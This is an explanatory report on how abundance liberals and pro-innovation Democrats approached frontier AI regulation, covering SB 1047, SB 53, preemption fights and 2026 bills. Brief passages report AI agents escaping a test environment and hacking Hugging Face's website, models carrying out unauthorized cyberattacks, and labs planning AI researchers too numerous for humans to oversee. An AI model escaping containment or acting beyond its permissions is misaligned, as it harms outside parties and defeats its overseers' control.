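# Abundance Liberals, Pro-Innovation Democrats and the Regulation of Frontier AI

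## Who are the abundance liberals and pro-innovation Democrats?

Abundance liberalism is the view that liberal government should increase the supply of housing, energy and technology, partly by removing its own procedural barriers. It became a recognized current in the Democratic Party in 2025, just as Congress and the states began to fight over rules for the most capable AI systems. The people who shaped the party's response to that fight fall into three overlapping groups: the writers and organizations of the abundance movement, centrist officials who care a great deal about economic growth, and House members whose districts have many technology companies. "Pro-innovation Democrats" is a looser label, with no formal membership, for officials who give heavy weight to growth and technological leadership when they judge AI rules.

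The views of abundance liberals and pro-innovation Democrats now have practical weight because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centers then.

### The abundance writers and their institutions

The movement's best-known statement is *Abundance*, which the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson published in March 2025. Glastris and Weisberg, in *The Meager Agenda of Abundance Liberals*, summarize its premise that environmental statutes, zoning rules and agency procedures raise the cost of things the country needs and slow their construction.

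Thompson makes a historical version of the argument in *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (DiResta, Frazier and colleagues, 2025). From the New Deal through the 1950s, American government built roads, houses and rural power lines, and in doing so it flattened some poor neighborhoods and damaged the environment. Liberals responded in the 1960s and 1970s with laws that let individuals sue to stop both government and business from changing the physical world. Thompson credits that generation with cleaner air and water, but the same procedures now delay the building of apartments and clean power. As evidence, he points out that Texas, not California, leads the country in building renewable energy, which is embarrassing for Democrats.

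The abundance agenda includes an active role for government. One of Thompson's main examples is Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that sped up Covid vaccines in 2020. Officials backed several vaccine technologies at once, helped pay for trials, contracted with a glassmaker for vials that would survive extreme cold, then bought the doses and gave them away. *The prehistory, present, and future of abundance, with Steve Teles* is a conversation between Lindsey (2025) and Teles, a political scientist and senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Teles said that much of abundance is about deregulating the state, whereas the old quarrel between left and right was about deregulating the market. Someone who wants to free a transit agency from lawsuits may therefore still want oversight of AI companies.

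Teles also thinks the movement is new only in how it combines older parts. Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* had divided politics into people who welcome change and people who resist it. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley had attacked what he called the procedure fetish in American government. Housing activists in the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement had shown that people will organize for new construction, which political scientists had thought nearly impossible. After a carbon-pricing bill failed under President Obama, some climate advocates stopped trying to make dirty energy more expensive and worked on making clean energy cheaper instead.

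The Niskanen Center developed many of the resulting policies, and The Atlantic called the center the closest thing the agenda has to an institutional home. Inclusive Abundance, an advocacy organization, promotes the agenda to lawmakers. By June 2025, Lindsey noted, a bipartisan House caucus on abundance themes had formed under Democratic guidance.

Progress studies is a neighboring movement with a different starting point. In a July 2019 article, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed a new field that would study how progress happens and how to speed it up. The extract in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019) defines progress as economic, technological and scientific advancement, along with cultural and organizational change. Collison later listed the magazine *Works in Progress* among the things that grew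 from the article. The field is not tied to a political party. Cowen is a libertarian, but he wants a state capable of doing big things.

Teles therefore describes abundance as a separate axis that cuts across left and right. Klein and Thompson support abundance, as do socialists who admire the French planners of the 1950s and conservatives at the Foundation for American Innovation. They all want material plenty but disagree about how to reach it.

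AI is a small part of most of this work. Lindsey's list of the issues the movement combined covers housing, infrastructure, state capacity, paperwork and transmission lines. When DiResta asked Thompson where to start, he said housing. Glastris and Weisberg include AI among the technologies that abundance liberals would unleash, but they list it alongside desalination and geothermal power. Many abundance advocates work only on housing and energy and have taken no public position on frontier AI, so their silence should not be counted as opposition to regulation.

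Glastris and Weisberg also argue that the movement sees the faults of government clearly but says almost nothing about the alliance between very large companies and antigovernment politicians. This criticism is more relevant to AI than they could have known in early 2025.

### Centrist officials and growth-minded governors

In the House, the party's business-friendly moderates are organized as the New Democrat Coalition. Outside Washington, the most visible figures are governors. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, from December 2025, put Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan on the side of the party that welcomes AI. Both had courted AI companies, and Shapiro promised to "defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy." Shapiro is also a favorite of abundance writers. Lindsey cited his rebuilding of a collapsed highway overpass in a couple of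 weeks as proof that government can work. Gavin Newsom of California belongs in this group too, though his record on AI bills is more complicated, with one famous veto and several signed into law.

Democrats who favor growth split over a draft federal AI law in June 2026. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released the draft with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Mollenkamp reported that two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California, had signed on. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft the day it was released. The commission's leaders, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Both sides invoked innovation. Trahan promised not to smother it, and the commission's name includes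 the phrase "innovation economy."

Money and power bills also put pressure on the group. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, calls for tax disclosure and an end to federal subsidies for projects whose costs fall on their neighbors. Warner is a centrist from Virginia, the state with the densest cluster of data centers. By November, *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) described the party's task as lowering power bills without stalling the AI investment that was helping to drive the economy.

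### Members from technology districts

Ro Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley, and Zoe Lofgren represents San Jose and the area to its south. Both know the tech industry well and have its employees as constituents, so they might be expected to defend it. They appeared to do so in August 2024, when both opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

Khanna's case is the reason to distrust the category. Sixteen months later, Axios grouped Khanna with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among the progressives most critical of AI companies, and by September 2026 he was planning a bill to ban AI that improves itself. Readers can expect a member whose district is full of engineers to pay attention to AI, but they can't infer from the district how the member will vote or how long that position will last.

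### What a frontier model is, and why laws count computation

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the models covered by the term change as the technology advances. Two years ago the public knew AI mostly as a tool that helped with research and pictures. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) describes today's frontier models as solving complex, multi-step problems on their own, writing their own internal code and, in some cases, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.

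"Most capable" is too vague for a law, so legislators have usually defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, reaching that threshold would take one chip roughly 3,200 years, or ten thousand chips running nonstop about four months.

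A computation threshold is attractive because developers have to plan and pay for computation, so they can tell beforehand whether the law will apply. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms. But computation is only a proxy for ability. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation, and a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model trained below it. SB 53 adds a second test, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

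Some later bills define their target by what a system can do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 covers AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, along with warning signs such as the capacity to deceive people. These capabilities are closer to what people fear, but they are also much harder to measure.

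### Four kinds of rule

A transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them decide whether to release a model. Its effectiveness depends on someone reading the plans and acting on what they find. SB 53 is the leading example. Doris Matsui (2025), a House Democrat from Sacramento, praised it in a letter as a framework that protects the public without slowing innovation, and noted that leading AI companies supported the approach.

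Liability leaves decisions to the company but lets people harmed by its product sue for damages, which gives it a reason to be careful. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But courts act after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Mandatory insurance is one response, since an insurer has to judge the risk before anything goes wrong.

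Under licensing, a developer needs a government agency's approval before it trains or releases a model. Supporters usually compare this to the licensing of nuclear plants and aircraft. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) found that both Khanna and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, made that comparison in September 2026. Licensing is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the instincts of abundance liberals, because it requires a new approval for a new technology.

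An outright ban removes the decision altogether, either permanently or until some condition is met. Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the work of making better AI systems, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. The bill would also license frontier models and require developers to carry extensive liability insurance, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The Sanders and Casar bill would likewise ban superintelligence and require government approval before other advanced systems are released to the public. A politician who "supports AI regulation" may therefore support one or several of these measures.

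A House bill of July 2026 does not fit the scheme. It would let the government shut down or restrict a risky model already in use, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

### Preemption, and two different moratoriums

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can replace state rules with a national standard, or it can forbid states to act and set no standard of its own. A state-law moratorium is a federal ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years. In the summer of 2025, Congress came close to passing a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. House Republicans later failed to attach a moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

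President Trump then pressed for a national framework. In a December 2025 executive order, he complained of a patchwork of state laws and directed officials to draft recommendations for Congress, which they released the following March, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have both required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models," in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

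A data center pause differs from a moratorium on state AI laws, although politicians often call both moratoriums. It temporarily halts the construction of new data centers, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI, in a town, a state or the whole country. Sanders called for a national pause in December 2025. A pause restricts the industry, whereas a state-law moratorium generally benefits it by restricting legislatures. The two can coexist. The White House plan of March 2026 would have let states keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, so a town could still have refused a data center after losing its say over AI models.

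### Timeline, August 2024 to December 2026

- August 2024: Eight California House Democrats, including Khanna and Lofgren, urge Newsom to veto SB 1047.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- March 2025: Klein and Thompson publish *Abundance*.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year state-law moratorium.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order on a national AI framework; Sanders calls for a national data center pause.
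- March 2026: The White House publishes its recommendations on preemption.
- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release their draft bill.
- July 2026: House members unveil the "kill switch" bill.
- September 2026: Newsom signs two more AI safety bills; Sanders and Casar unveil their superintelligence ban; Khanna announces the Human Control Over AI Act.
- November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress.
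- December 2026: Democrats prepare AI legislation for the new Congress.

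## What does abundance thinking say about regulating AI?

Abundance liberals have no agreed position on rules for frontier models. They developed their argument for housing and energy, and it leads to a clear position on AI only once someone has decided how dangerous the models are. In one week of September 2026, four writers in or near the movement publicly addressed that question, and all four treated the danger as serious. Some of their colleagues would have preferred to leave AI alone.

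### The argument, step by step

Abundance thinking holds that homes and clean power are scarce in much of America largely because of government choices, and that governments can choose differently. In the conversation with DiResta and colleagues, Thompson started with housing because Americans spend more on it than on anything else. He said that state and local rules, often worst in the most progressive places, keep builders from meeting demand. He added that the five states with the highest rates of homelessness all have Democratic governments.

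In the abundance argument, well-meant rules produce this result because each review, hearing or right to sue gives somebody a way to stop a project, and the risk of being stopped grows with each one. Suppose a building needs ten separate approvals and has a 90 percent chance of getting each, independent of the others. Its chance of getting all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, even though no reviewer is hostile.

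The people who use these points are also unrepresentative. Thompson described council meetings where the fifty or sixty residents who come to speak about a development tend to be richer and whiter than the city as a whole and to own their homes. In Durham, one woman objected that a new neighbor might kill her diabetic horse by feeding it an apple. The people who would have rented the apartments don't attend, and many of them don't yet know that they would live there.

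In abundance thinking, officials should judge themselves by what gets built. Thompson wants a politics that achieves outcomes "without becoming subordinate to processes." He says the state should act as a "bottleneck detective", with officials choosing a goal, examining every step needed to reach it and removing whatever is in the way. His model is Operation Warp Speed, which cut the record time for developing a vaccine from eight or nine years to ten months.

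In *Does Abundance Start at Home?*, Kelsey Piper and Jasmine Sun accepted most of the diagnosis, but each had objections. Piper, a journalist who writes for the abundance magazine The Argument, described herself as more libertarian than Klein and Thompson. She cares more about letting people do things than about letting the government do things, and she doubts that any policy will make government good at huge projects. Sun, a writer and former product manager, disliked Thompson's claim that elections give citizens enough of a voice. She agreed that people mostly use their voice to block things, but she wanted to know why blocking had become the normal way to take part.

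### AI in the book's opening scene

Klein and Thompson open *Abundance* with an imagined future made possible by the widely shared wealth that AI produces. The New Republic, which is hostile to the movement, pointed this out in early 2026 in *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*. It also noted that Klein wanted the project to repair relations between progressives and technology.

The scene depends on very capable AI being safe enough to rely on, and on its profits reaching people who own no shares in AI companies. Removing veto points achieves neither. Making the AI safe needs technical work and probably some rules, and spreading the profits needs taxes, public ownership or another way of moving money.

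Piper has since questioned whether the outcome would be attractive even if both go well. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, the commentator Richard Hanania (2026) quotes her essay about a world where output rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold but most people still have little to look forward to. She thinks a society with such powerful AI should be able to build something its members are eager to live in. Hanania replied that she should stop demanding the impossible. Abundance writers have usually treated material plenty as the goal, so Piper's doubt is more fundamental than a disagreement about safety rules.

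### What carries over from housing to frontier models

An AI law can fail in the same ways as a housing law, and compliance costs are the clearest example. Much of the work of writing a safety plan, testing a model and keeping records costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. A $5 million compliance program would take 1 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but half the revenue at a company with $10 million. This is a good reason to reserve the heaviest duties for large developers, as California did in SB 53.

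Established companies may also come to like the rules. Homeowners gain when a city refuses permits to newcomers, because scarcity raises the price of existing houses. An AI company that already had a license would similarly gain from a slow licensing office. The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) writes in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* that many people outside the industry now suspect such a motive. When executives say that AI is dangerous, these people hear marketing, or an attempt to get rules written for the companies' benefit. Yglesias disagrees, but the incentive exists whether or not the executives are sincere.

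Rules can also fail to achieve their purpose, as when a computation threshold leaves out a dangerous model or no official reads a required safety plan. Abundance writers have spent years describing environmental reviews that do not protect the environment, so they are well placed to notice the same failure in AI regulation.

They also propose remedies. Piper and Sun discussed a proposal from Buffy Wicks, a California assembly member, to seek out comments from residents who would never come to a planning meeting, but to close the comment period on a fixed date. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, told Sun that officials there had used a similar method. They lengthened some comment periods to 60 days, stopped at the deadline, and then moved quickly because people had already raised their objections.

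An AI licensing office could have a deadline too, with a set number of days to test a model and decide whether to approve it. Automatic approval when the office misses the deadline makes sense for an apartment building, but it would let through a model that might cause serious harm even if doubts about its safety remained.

James Pethokoukis, of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, uses the abundance movement's vocabulary to attack AI rules. Addressing readers who favor growth, progress and abundance in August 2026, he warned that the AI safety establishment was "already printing the permission slips" (Pethokoukis 2026, *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*). The phrase describes licensing well but is a poor description of a transparency law.

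### What does not carry over

Blocking an apartment building hurts people who need homes and spares the neighbors some noise and lost parking. An unsafe frontier model could do very serious harm to people everywhere, including people who never used it, so delaying its release could prevent much more harm than blocking a building does.

Delaying the release of a model is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause, is greater than the benefit lost during the delay. If a model would be worth $100 billion a year, a six-month delay costs $50 billion. If the possible disaster would cost $10 trillion, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. For an apartment building, the possible loss is so small that delaying construction is almost never worthwhile.

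Neither side can win the argument by pointing to a single term in the same formula. If officials fill the six months with paperwork that makes nobody safer, p is zero and the delay does only harm. If AI would have found new medicines in that time, B is large, and the delay also leads to deaths.

Abundance liberals already reason this way about energy. Thompson told DiResta that clean energy needs public action because markets can't account for pollution and government can. Likewise, AI developers would not pay for most of the damage an accident did to strangers. Thompson (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that in 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some of the harm from OpenAI's test therefore fell on a company outside the test.

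Frontier AI also differs from construction in who is missing from the room. At Thompson's council meeting, a vocal minority wants to prevent construction that would benefit the absent majority. In frontier AI, the minority in the room consists of companies that want to build, and everybody else shares the danger as well as the gains. In September, Piper (2026) argued in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that the public doesn't know what the leading labs intend and would try to stop them if it did. If Piper is right, Thompson's advice to officials to remember the people who did not come to the meeting becomes a reason for stronger control over the labs.

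Frontier AI also lacks the problem that abundance policies were meant to solve. Klein and Thompson complain that Americans can't get things built, but AI companies are able to build. Piper cites figures from OpenAI, which reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The New Republic makes the same point about data centers, which companies are building quickly even where neighbors oppose the projects through hearings and lawsuits.

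Operation Warp Speed, the movement's favorite success story, offers abundance liberals a possible compromise between Pethokoukis's position and a ban. Officials paid to speed up the vaccine trials but did not skip them. The same approach to AI would mean paying for more testers, better tests and secure places to run them, so that a serious review takes weeks instead of years. But it depends on tests that can find the danger. A vaccine trial measures how many people fall ill, and AI researchers have no equally settled measure of whether a model will misbehave once it is in use.

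Much of this depends on whether AI resembles earlier technologies. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, May 2026) treats that as the fundamental question. Thompson begins with the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in April 2025 that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. Society adapted to those over decades, making rules as problems appeared. Piper accepts that this could work for AI if each new generation of models brought a noticeable but not shocking improvement. She worries that recursive self-improvement could produce several generations before a legislature had finished its hearings on the first.

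### Klein's agenda for public AI

Klein took an interest in AI before most political columnists did. In 2021, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he named AI as a subject that Washington would regret neglecting. In March 2023, he asked readers in *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023) to consider that Google's chief executive might be right to call AI more profound than electricity or fire. Later that year he returned to the podcast to discuss what governments and AI labs should do differently. He discussed the role of government again in December 2025, in The Last Invention's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025).

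In his New York Times column of May 31, 2026, "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands," Klein complained that the policy debate had become lopsided, concentrating on preventing harm. *We Must Shape AI's Future for Society, Not Just Prevent Its Harms*, an online digest of the column, lists the harms as job loss, surveillance, bioweapons, concentrated wealth and loss of control. Klein wanted the debate to also cover what AI could do for society as a whole, not only for businesses and individual users.

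His answer was a program of public investment. A summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote for New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026) sets out its parts:

- The public would control an AI model close to the frontier.
- Universities and public agencies would get subsidized computing power, because they have far less of it than a bank such as Goldman Sachs.
- The government would guarantee a market for AI-driven solutions to public problems. A company that knows a buyer is waiting can risk money on a problem that would otherwise earn it nothing.
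- Agencies would use AI to help people find their way through government services.
- Public money would pay for clean new datasets.

Klein's best evidence for the last item is the Protein Data Bank, a collection that the public has funded since the 1970s. AI systems trained on it learned to predict the shapes of proteins, one of the field's great scientific successes. The company that trained the model got the attention, but its work depended on decades of routine record-keeping by others. Klein also pointed to AI's results in detecting pancreatic cancer, forecasting weather and finding a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. He argued that such benefits will not reach the public automatically.

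This is recognizably an abundance program, with guaranteed markets borrowed from Operation Warp Speed. It would do more than deregulation to bring about the shared wealth described in the book's opening scene. But it complements regulation and can't replace it, because a government could carry out every item and still have no rule about when a private company may release a dangerous model.

A public frontier model might help regulators indirectly, since officials who had trained one would better understand the companies they oversee. But Piper writes that pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a new model, plausibly costs a billion dollars. A public model would also add a developer at the frontier, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks the existing ones are moving too fast.

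### The turn toward safety in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by racing toward AI that improves itself. Thompson reported that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within a day, and that dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad called for new safety rules.

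Piper's essay had appeared that morning, and her evidence came from the labs' own announcements. OpenAI said it was making strong progress toward building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic said it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. The companies hope to run so many AI researchers that no human staff could watch them all. People would read AI-written reports about experiments that AI had designed and run. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

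Piper, who had found Klein and Thompson too fond of big government, concluded that government should regulate the labs. A person can evidently hold a libertarian view of housing and still favor regulating frontier AI. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote both pro-housing laws and SB 1047, had combined the two causes since 2024.

Thompson's September 10 essay focused on the gap between what AI's builders say and what they do. He has strong reasons to want AI to succeed. He told DiResta in 2025 that people live longer than they did a century ago because technology changed, and that the biggest question is how to speed up science itself. The New Republic calls him an enthusiastic fan of AI who has also written about its downsides.

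More than 1,000 people, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a July open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." It warned of a real risk that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Thompson observed that most of the signatories then went back to work on more powerful AI. He compared them to AI agents that keep writing down their reluctance to do a task while they continue doing it. He also asked whether their fears were justified or came from misconceptions about AI and China.

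In February, Yglesias (2026), who co-founded Vox and writes the newsletter Slow Boring, had seemed to take the opposite view. In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, he doubted the popular revolt that many commentators were predicting. Several AI executives had told him privately that they expected anti-AI populism to be a major issue in the 2028 election, but he was "pretty skeptical" because he thought opponents of data centers were worried about local effects, not AI. Pethokoukis agreed about the opponents in August, listing power, land and water as their usual complaints.

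The February article was a judgment about voters, and Yglesias's September 14 article was mostly about danger, so the two don't contradict each other. He had hosted Piper on a podcast to make the case for AI safety as early as March 2021. But he admitted misreading the public mood. He blamed his long familiarity with the subject for his failure to see Coxon's resignation as important until it became a national story. He realized that most people took quitting as proof that an AI researcher meant what he said.

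Yglesias's stated goal is to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement," and he thinks the order of the steps matters. He counts private testing and evaluation, unlike releasing models freely, as part of safety. He stopped short of urging every worried employee to resign. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 in large part because they feared a dangerous technology in the hands of one company, Google, so many people joined the industry because of their concerns. Yglesias also asked skeptics to argue about the risk itself and stop dwelling on how odd the people who worry about it are.

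Noah Smith, an economics writer popular with abundance readers, changed his position more than the others. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) wrote in December that the consequences of a godlike AI seemed unknowable at first sight, as if ants had tried five million years ago to guess what humans would do to their anthills. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) called on September 14 for making both the skeptics and China "properly scared." This strategy of persuasion could support many different laws.

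Two months later, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) wrote that nearly every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco concerned whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He had become increasingly skeptical that this was the right discussion. Someone who shares his doubt can still consider AI dangerous, because a model does not have to improve itself to help someone make a weapon. But if Smith is right, a law aimed mainly at recursive self-improvement would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

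### Should the movement have a position at all?

Marshall Kosloff, master of ceremonies at the Abundance 2025 conference, later recalled that when asked about the movement's line on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." A practical argument for this answer is that socialists and conservatives can work together on apartment permits without agreeing about AI, and a coalition gains little by adding a subject that divides it.

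But Kosloff's answer did not describe the movement accurately, as Austin Ahlman of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, told him on the podcast where Kosloff recalled giving it. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, had named AI as one of five core policy areas in its "Abundance Landscape" report, according to The New Republic. Transit, a favorite topic of abundance writers, was not on the list, though the group planned to add it in 2026. The report also included AI under energy policy, citing the large amount of power the technology will need.

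The conference schedule had about as many sessions on AI as on housing, and Dean Ball, who wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, was a featured speaker. The New Republic connects both to the movement's technology donors. An organization that makes AI a core area could still work for either better safety tests or fewer rules.

Some groups went further. The Abundance Institute encouraged the White House to try to override all state AI regulation by executive order, a position on preemption that many abundance liberals never took. As The New Republic concedes, nothing in abundance thought requires enthusiasm for AI.

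One critic had accused abundance advocates of selling AI, and by September 21 of the same year they were also being accused of panicking about it. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, blamed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence on an aversion to risk that he saw across the political spectrum. Both critics could name real examples. Organizers who shared Kosloff's preference could not correct either account, and they left groups such as the Abundance Institute to speak for the movement on state law.

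## Why did Silicon Valley's House Democrats oppose California's SB 1047?

In August 2024, seven months before *Abundance* came out, nine House Democrats from California opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Eight asked Governor Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, issued her own statement. They said that the evidence of danger was thin, that the bill neglected harms AI was already causing, that it would hurt freely downloadable models, that companies would leave California, and that Congress should act instead. Their doubts about the evidence were reasonable in 2024, but their confidence in Congress turned out to be misplaced.

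Only Lofgren, Khanna and Anna Eshoo represented Silicon Valley itself. Pelosi's district was in San Francisco. The other signers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), were Scott Peters of San Diego, Ami Bera from near Sacramento, and Tony Cárdenas, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa from greater Los Angeles.

### What the bill would have required

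The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to models that a developer made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of those models, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said such models would be substantially more powerful than any in existence, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

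The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. They also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

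Developers had duties at each stage of a model's life:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The plan had to describe how they would test for critical harms and when they would order a shutdown.
- Before release, they had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
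- Every year from 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance.
- After a safety incident, they had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general.

The shutdown requirement covered the training run, the model and any copies that the developer still controlled. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

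If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. A company that had spent $100 million on computing power would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages, so the company's total liability could exceed these amounts.

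SB 1047 did not require any official to approve a model in advance. Four professors who supported the bill, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, stressed this in a letter to state leaders (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). The bill combined transparency requirements with liability, and it was stricter than a pure transparency law because it forbade some releases.

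### What changed in August

On August 15, an Assembly committee passed the bill 11 to 3 with amendments that Wiener had accepted, many of them suggested by Anthropic. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have received the companies' safety plans, and left a nine-member board inside an existing agency. The bill now required companies to publish their plans. The amendments also dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety statements, which critics had used to claim that developers could go to jail. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could sue over poor safety practices only if they had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

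The most important change was to the legal standard. Earlier drafts required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough, while the final text required "reasonable care," the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Brookings judged that the new standard was probably less rigorous but gave companies more legal certainty, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years.

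IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that the amendments won cautious support from Anthropic. But Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance."

Some of the members' objections were to the bill as it stood before the committee amended it. Lofgren wrote to Wiener on August 7, Khanna issued a statement on August 13, and the eight members wrote to Newsom on August 15, before the committee acted. Pelosi's statement of August 16 and Lofgren and Eshoo's August 19 letter to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, came after the amendments.

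### Wiener's work on housing

Wiener was also one of the legislature's leading supporters of new housing. His 2017 bill, SB 35, required cities that had fallen behind on state housing targets to approve qualifying apartment projects without discretionary review. In 2025 the legislature passed his SB 79, which allows taller apartment buildings near major transit stops. These laws remove the kind of veto that Klein and Thompson criticize.

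SB 1047 is compatible with that record. Wiener rejected licensing, which Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended to Congress in 2023, as too invasive. His bill instead gave a few very large developers a duty of care and let them decide when to release their models, unless the risk was unreasonable. It also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which fits the abundance idea that government should expand supply.

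Still, supporting housing did not determine anyone's view of the bill. London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener, wrote that the bill needed more work and might add "unnecessary bureaucracy," according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

### Was there enough evidence to act?

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, raised the most detailed objections. In her August 7 letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the standards and tests behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped." A developer had no standardized way to confirm that a model could not cause a critical harm, yet might be liable for wrongly concluding that it could not. She also wrote that the bill required firms to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal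 agency, had not yet issued.

After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge." They noted that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. To show that some claims had not held up, they cited a 2023 paper arguing that the sudden new abilities reported in language models came largely from how researchers measured them.

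Wiener answered the first letter point by point on August 11 (Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). He wrote that NIST had published a detailed draft on dangerous models in July, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul that they would run safety tests, a promise the bill would make them keep. He added that legislators who insist on waiting for completely clear standards will never pass anything.

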